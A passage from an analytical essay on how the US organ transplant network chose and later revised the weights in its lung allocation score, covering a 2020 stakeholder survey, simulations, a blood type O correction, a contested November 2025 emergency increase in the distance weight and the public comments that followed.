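Over a range of 500 nautical miles, distance is no longer the most important factor. None of these percentages is the true weight, because distance did not have a linear effect under the old rules. It counted for nothing within a zone but outranked every other factor between zones. The estimate was still useful because it showed the committee that the old rules gave proximity far more weight than most people involved in transplants would say they did, but the committee needed to know which range the 81% referred to.

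### Asking 196 people

In 2020 the OPTN asked people to compare six attributes of the score in pairs, using Saaty's scale from 1 to 9. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reported answers from 196 people, of whom 44% were professionals at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients or recipients' family members. Participants who finished in one sitting spent an average of eight minutes on 16 comparisons.

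The OPTN also calculated weights that counted six groups of participants equally, so that hospital professionals would not dominate the result. Staff of organ recovery organisations ranked past donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. Only hospital professionals ranked medical urgency first. The lung committee also did the exercise, and the report lists its answers beside the others.

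| Attribute | Old policy (estimate) | Lung committee | Survey, groups counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 7% | 27% | 18% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 10% | 19% |
| Candidate's age | 4% | 26% | 22% |
| Distance or placement efficiency | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| Candidate biology | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Past donors | not included | 9% | 11% |

The age row needs careful reading because the old policy favoured adults over young children when allocating adult donors' lungs, while the survey asked about giving children priority.

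The committee's column adds up to 91. Rounding six figures to whole numbers can shift a total by at most three points, which could explain the survey's 98 but not the committee's total. The committee's figure for candidate biology should probably be 19% instead of 10%, which would bring the total to 100. That would also explain why the report ranks biology third for the committee and survival after transplant fourth, although the table gives both 10%. It would also match the report's statement that the committee gave equity 54%, the sum of 26, 9 and 19.

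The committee's minutes from October 2020, which the OPTN (2020) also published, support the correction by converting the weights into distances. Under the committee's weights, having blood type O rather than AB would help a candidate as much as being 1,985 nautical miles closer to the donor. Under the survey's weights, the equivalent distance would be 1,645 nautical miles. The committee must therefore have given biology more weight relative to distance than the survey did, which is true if its figure for biology was 19% (19/9 is more than 18/10) and false if it was 10%. An outsider can find and correct this error only because the OPTN released several overlapping accounts. If a company published one table of weights, a misprint in it could easily go unnoticed.

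### From answers to weights

The survey asked how important each attribute was without saying how much of it was at stake, a weakness that swing weighting is meant to fix. OPTN staff showed committee members the resulting exchange rates. Under the old policy, a patient expected to live one day less on the waiting list gained as much priority as one who was 1.2 nautical miles closer to the donor. The equivalent distance was 27 nautical miles under the survey's weights and 47 under the committee's own. One member found these figures unsettling and would have answered differently if the comparisons had included numbers. Another said that some patients had found the exercise stressful because they felt they were playing God.

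Staff had considered asking people to choose between detailed cases instead, but thought patients would find this harder. They also told members that the survey answers were not binding, and the committee later departed from them. Ten members wanted to remove the priority for past donors, because few lung patients have donated a kidney and those who have do not need lungs because of the donation. The final score kept the priority, at 5 points. The survey asked about survival in the first year after a transplant, and several members said they would have given survival more weight over a longer period. The final score uses five years and gives survival a weight of 25, compared with 10% and 19% in the table.

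The network then tested possible weights in a simulation study led by Valapour. The study compared six versions of the score with the old system, using people on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019, and measured how many got transplants and how many died waiting. The public could comment on the result in 2021, when Miller's *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* set out the proposed weights and rating scales and their likely effects on particular groups of patients. The OPTN's Board considered the plan that December. The committee chose the final weights of 25, 25, 15, 25 and 10 after seeing all this evidence, and no formula connects them to the survey. Understanding why it chose them requires reading the proposal and the minutes alongside the weights.

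### The first results

The early results were good overall. A 2026 review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list. Access seemed to improve for short candidates, women and some patients whose antibodies rule out many donors. People with blood type O were still at a disadvantage, and lungs were travelling further.

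The problem with blood type O had appeared within months. People with type O can normally accept lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs can go to almost anyone. The old rules protected type O patients by ranking candidates with the donor's blood type above those with a different but compatible type, and the new score dropped this priority. Neeraj Sinha, who later wrote to the OPTN about the policy's history, says the simulations had underestimated the effect and transplant rates for type O patients fell unexpectedly. In September 2023 the network raised the maximum for blood type to 5 points, which improved those rates.

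The repair was quick, and because the score was published, it was easy to say what had changed. But people discovered the problem by counting who received transplants, much as Lighthouse Reports discovered Smart Check's bias against parents. No one had noticed it from the published weights.

### The emergency change of November 2025

The next dispute was about whether the organisations that recover organs were following the ranking. They sometimes skip down the list and offer lungs to a candidate with a lower score, often because they fear the organs will go to waste while they work through the names. The OPTN calls this allocation out of sequence. An HRSA official told the lung committee that it had affected about 15% of lungs in 2024.

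In October 2025 HRSA reported that the practice had grown since the new score began. One explanation was complexity. The score mixes nearby and distant candidates, so the organisation offering the lungs must deal with more hospitals. The OPTN Board heard on 7 November that the number of hospitals on each list had risen by half since 2023 (OPTN, 2025). The committee had been working on a further improvement for blood type O, but the Board told it to deal with complexity first. On 30 October committee members saw simulations of a higher weight on placement efficiency (OPTN, 2025). They had to produce a proposal by 20 November, although the original weights had taken years to set.

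Minutes that the OPTN (2025) published for 17 November describe three options, each with a new distance scale and its own weight.

| Option | New distance scale | Efficiency weight | Hospitals among the first 25 candidates (median, previously 16) | Simulated deaths on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Falls to 50% of the points between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles | 18% | 14 | Stable |
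| 2 | Falls to 25% of the points over the same distances | 15% | 14 | Slightly higher, within the margin of error |
| 3 | Full points up to 100 nautical miles, then falls to 25% | 10% | 15 | Rising |

All three options shortened the median journey by about 100 nautical miles and modestly reduced complexity. They also slightly reduced transplant rates for children and possibly for the shortest candidates, most of whom are women. One member pointed out that a hospital has an hour to answer the first notification and then half an hour for each candidate, so working through 20 candidates can take 11 hours wherever the hospitals are.

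HRSA's best evidence was that compliance had fallen in the Northeast and the Midwest, where the new score had changed allocation most, and not in the West, where it had changed little. That pattern makes a coincidence less likely, but it does not show that distance caused the decline or that a higher weight would help. Out-of-sequence allocation had been falling for two months without any change to the score. Members also noted that the Board had approved several efficiency measures that nobody had put into effect.

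All 12 members who voted recommended leaving the weights alone and watching the trend. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the Board insisted. Nine chose option 2 and three abstained. Three days later, according to an OPTN summary (2025), the Board adopted option 2 as an emergency action by 30 votes to 2. It knew that out-of-sequence allocation was approaching its earlier level. Members discussed whether the improvement would last once people were no longer being observed, and what the decision would mean for similar scores for other organs, which the OPTN had put on hold.

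The Board's summary of the simulations is misleading because it makes an efficiency weight of 15% look like a natural limit. According to the summary, deaths on the waiting list rose once the weight passed 15%, whichever scale was used. But according to the committee's minutes, deaths were stable up to a weight of about 18% under option 1 and began rising at 10% under option 3.

### What the new weight did

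The Board offset the extra 5 points by cutting every other part of the score in proportion. Their combined total fell from 90 points to 85, so each part kept about 94% of its weight.

| Part of the score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list survival | 25 | 23.61 |
| Post-transplant outcomes | 25 | 23.61 |
| Candidate biology | 15 | 14.17 |
| Patient access | 25 | 23.61 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 |

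Suppose that candidate X has ratings of 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0.2 on these five parts, in order, and candidate Y has 0.45, 0.55, 0.1, 0 and 0.8. X is a little sicker, would live a little longer with new lungs, and is harder to match. Y is much closer to the donor. Under the old weights, X totals 35.5 (12.5 + 15 + 6 + 0 + 2) and Y totals 34.5 (11.25 + 13.75 + 1.5 + 0 + 8), so X gets the first offer. Under the new weights, X totals 34.6 and Y totals 37.0, so Y gets the first offer. The order switches when the efficiency weight reaches about 11.5.

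That calculation holds the ratings fixed, but the Board also replaced the distance scale. Readers can separate the two changes using the formulas in the policy document.

| Distance in nautical miles | Old scale, weight 10 | Old scale, weight 15 | New scale, weight 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 250 | 8.6 | 13.0 | 12.9 |
| 400 | 8.4 | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 3.8 |
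| 2,000 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 2.9 |

A candidate 1,000 nautical miles away used to score about 1.3 points lower than one 400 nautical miles away. Raising the weight alone would have widened the gap to 1.9 points, but the higher weight and the new scale together widened it to 9 points.

For example, two candidates offered type O lungs might differ only in blood type and distance from the donor. One has type O and is 1,000 nautical miles away, and the other has type AB and is 400 nautical miles away. Type O candidates received 5 points for blood type under the old policy and receive 4.72 under the new one, while type AB candidates receive none. Under the old policy, the type O candidate would have led by 3.7 points. If the Board had raised the weight but kept the old scale, the lead would have been 2.8 points. Under the policy the Board adopted, the type O candidate trails by 4.3 points.

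A distant candidate must also now be more urgent to outrank a nearer one. Suppose the nearer candidate is expected to survive the whole year without a transplant, and so gets no points for urgency. Under the old policy, the distant candidate would have ranked higher if expected to live less than about 275 days of that year without a transplant. The threshold is now about 102 days.

The Board's resolution gives the new percentage but does not describe the new scale. Anyone who read only "from 10% to 15%" would miss most of the change for distant patients. The OPTN published the formulas, but working out their effect takes some patience.

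### The comments of 2026

The Board called the change an emergency, but in February 2026 the OPTN (2026) recorded that it had not yet taken effect. The change took effect on 7 May, more than five months after the vote. Public comment came after the decision and ran until 3 July.

The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group, had already written to ask for an explanation of the process and the timing. It then joined a campaign with a professional society for heart and lung transplantation. The foundation reported that supporters had sent nearly 350 comments before the deadline, and it hoped for more than 500. It also offered a letter template that took a minute to fill in, so the total is better evidence of how well opponents organised than of how many people had studied the policy.

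The template wrongly says that the Board took all five points from categories describing a patient's medical condition, a small error that readers can check. The medical categories (urgency, survival and biology) lost 3.6 points in total. The other 1.4 came from the categories for children and past donors.

Longer comments to the OPTN drew more on what the network had disclosed. The University of Minnesota's lung programme objected that the Board had cut points for blood type, antibodies and height, even though patients who receive these points often need lungs from further away. LifeLink of Georgia, an organisation that recovers organs, accepted the Board's right to decide but asked it to acknowledge the committee's recommendation, explain why it had rejected that recommendation and state how it would watch for harm. Judged by the publicity condition that Wong took from Daniels and Sabin,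 the Board had disclosed its priorities much better than its reasons.

The surgical and medical directors of the lung programme at Tampa General Hospital worried about older patients with scarred lungs, who often deteriorate quickly. They argued that these patients already lose points for expected survival and may now also lose distant offers, which hospitals unwilling to travel can already filter out. The new weights slightly reduce the survival penalty. An older candidate with a survival rating of 0.5 now trails a younger one with a rating of 0.7 by 4.7 points for expected survival, instead of 5. Whether this outweighs the loss of distant offers depends on where suitable donors are.

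Sinha's comment was the most specific. He wanted the old weights back, but suggested that if the Board kept 15 points for efficiency, it should take the extra 5 entirely from the 20 points for children, leaving blood type, antibodies and height untouched. Many people would dislike the idea, but it shows that cutting the other weights in proportion was also a choice, though it looks neutral. Sinha also complained that nobody had modelled the combined effect of three successive changes to the treatment of blood type, and observed that a six-month delay was hard to reconcile with an emergency.

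The Board may eventually have better evidence. The OPTN plans to compare transplant rates, deaths and out-of-sequence allocation before and after the change, for groups defined by age, blood type, height and other characteristics. In June 2026, however, HRSA was still building the dashboards that would show out-of-sequence allocation for each organ (OPTN, 2026). Harm will also be hard to detect quickly because few candidates die on the waiting list in any one period, as a statistician's group had warned the committee.

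The OPTN's agenda for the Board's 20 August meeting listed no vote on lungs (OPTN, 2026). The emergency change expires in May 2027, 12 months after it took effect, unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it. This expiry is one of the better features of the process, because the earlier weights return if the Board does nothing.

### Starting from the results

For kidneys, the OPTN explored a different way to choose weights. Its kidney committee worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on multi-objective optimisation, which starts from the results people want and searches for weights that produce them. Because a full simulation of one set of weights is slow, the researchers trained a machine learning model on many simulations to estimate quickly the results of weights they had not simulated. Theodore Papalexopoulos, Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues described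 this approach to organ allocation in *Ethics-by-Design* (2022).

A committee member could ask, for example, for the fewest deaths on the waiting list with a median travel distance below 250 nautical miles and a transplant rate for blood type O within 5% of the average. The program would return weights that meet these limits, or show that none do. The member could then relax one limit and see what improved. No one would have to say whether biology is "three times as important" as distance. The value judgements would also be easier to discuss, because patients can understand a limit on travel distance or a gap in transplant rates.

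The method still depends on the simulator. If a simulation underestimates the harm to people with type O blood, as Sinha says happened with lungs, the program will recommend unfair weights that appear fair. People must also choose the limits, and if a member never asks about short candidates, the resulting policy may treat them badly.

The OPTN has paused the kidney project while it deals with unused kidneys and out-of-sequence allocation, so the lung decision mattered to the Board for other organs too. The Board's resolution applies to every active policy that gives weight to placement efficiency, so it also set an expectation for scores the network has not finished.

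### Public rationing and private models

In *Medical Governance* (2010), the political scientist David Weimer studied the OPTN and argued that such a private, non-profit body can make rules faster than a government agency and use medical evidence better, while protecting the public interest more than a commercial firm would. The correction for blood type O fits that account well, but the emergency change fits it badly, since the Board overruled the specialists on a question of evidence after three weeks of simulations, under pressure from the agency that oversees it. Publishing the weights did not prevent this, but it let patients discover what had happened, calculate who would lose, and propose alternatives before the change became permanent.

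People who commented in 2026 mostly objected to the size of the efficiency weight and to how the Board raised it. Few people asked the network to hide its priorities again, although Calabresi and Bobbitt might have expected published weights to make rationing intolerable. Some survey participants did find the choices distressing. The commenters chose to write, so their comments are weak evidence about the wider public.

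Unlike a private employer or lender, the OPTN has no competitors, and so no trade-secret reason to hide its formulas, and federal rules require it to review its allocation policies periodically. Hospitals must report deaths on the waiting list, so the OPTN also learns what happens to the people it passes over, whereas an employer rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed. If a firm published its weights, critics would therefore have less evidence to check them against, unless the firm also reported results for the people it turned away.

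The lung score's weights rank patients directly by their medical needs, age and location, while an employer's fairness weights usually apply to gaps between groups and help choose a model. The lung score contains no weight on the gap between men and women. Women benefit from the 5 points for height because more of them are short, and nobody has to enter a candidate's sex. An employer that published a weight on racial parity would take a risk under American law that the OPTN does not take by publishing a weight on height.

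Gaming is a greater risk for the lung score than for most fairness weights. A candidate's predicted survival depends partly on treatment, including assisted ventilation, so a hospital could in principle raise a patient's score by treating them more aggressively. The distance weight is harder to game because a hospital can't change its distance from a donor.

People sometimes override the computer's ranking of lung patients, just as recruiters and loan officers override their models, and this is the closest parallel with a private firm. In 2024 roughly one set of lungs in seven went to somebody out of order, and a patient who lost an offer this way could not have known it from the published score. A firm that discloses how it weighs fairness would also need to report how often its staff depart from the model's ranking, and which groups gain or lose when they do.
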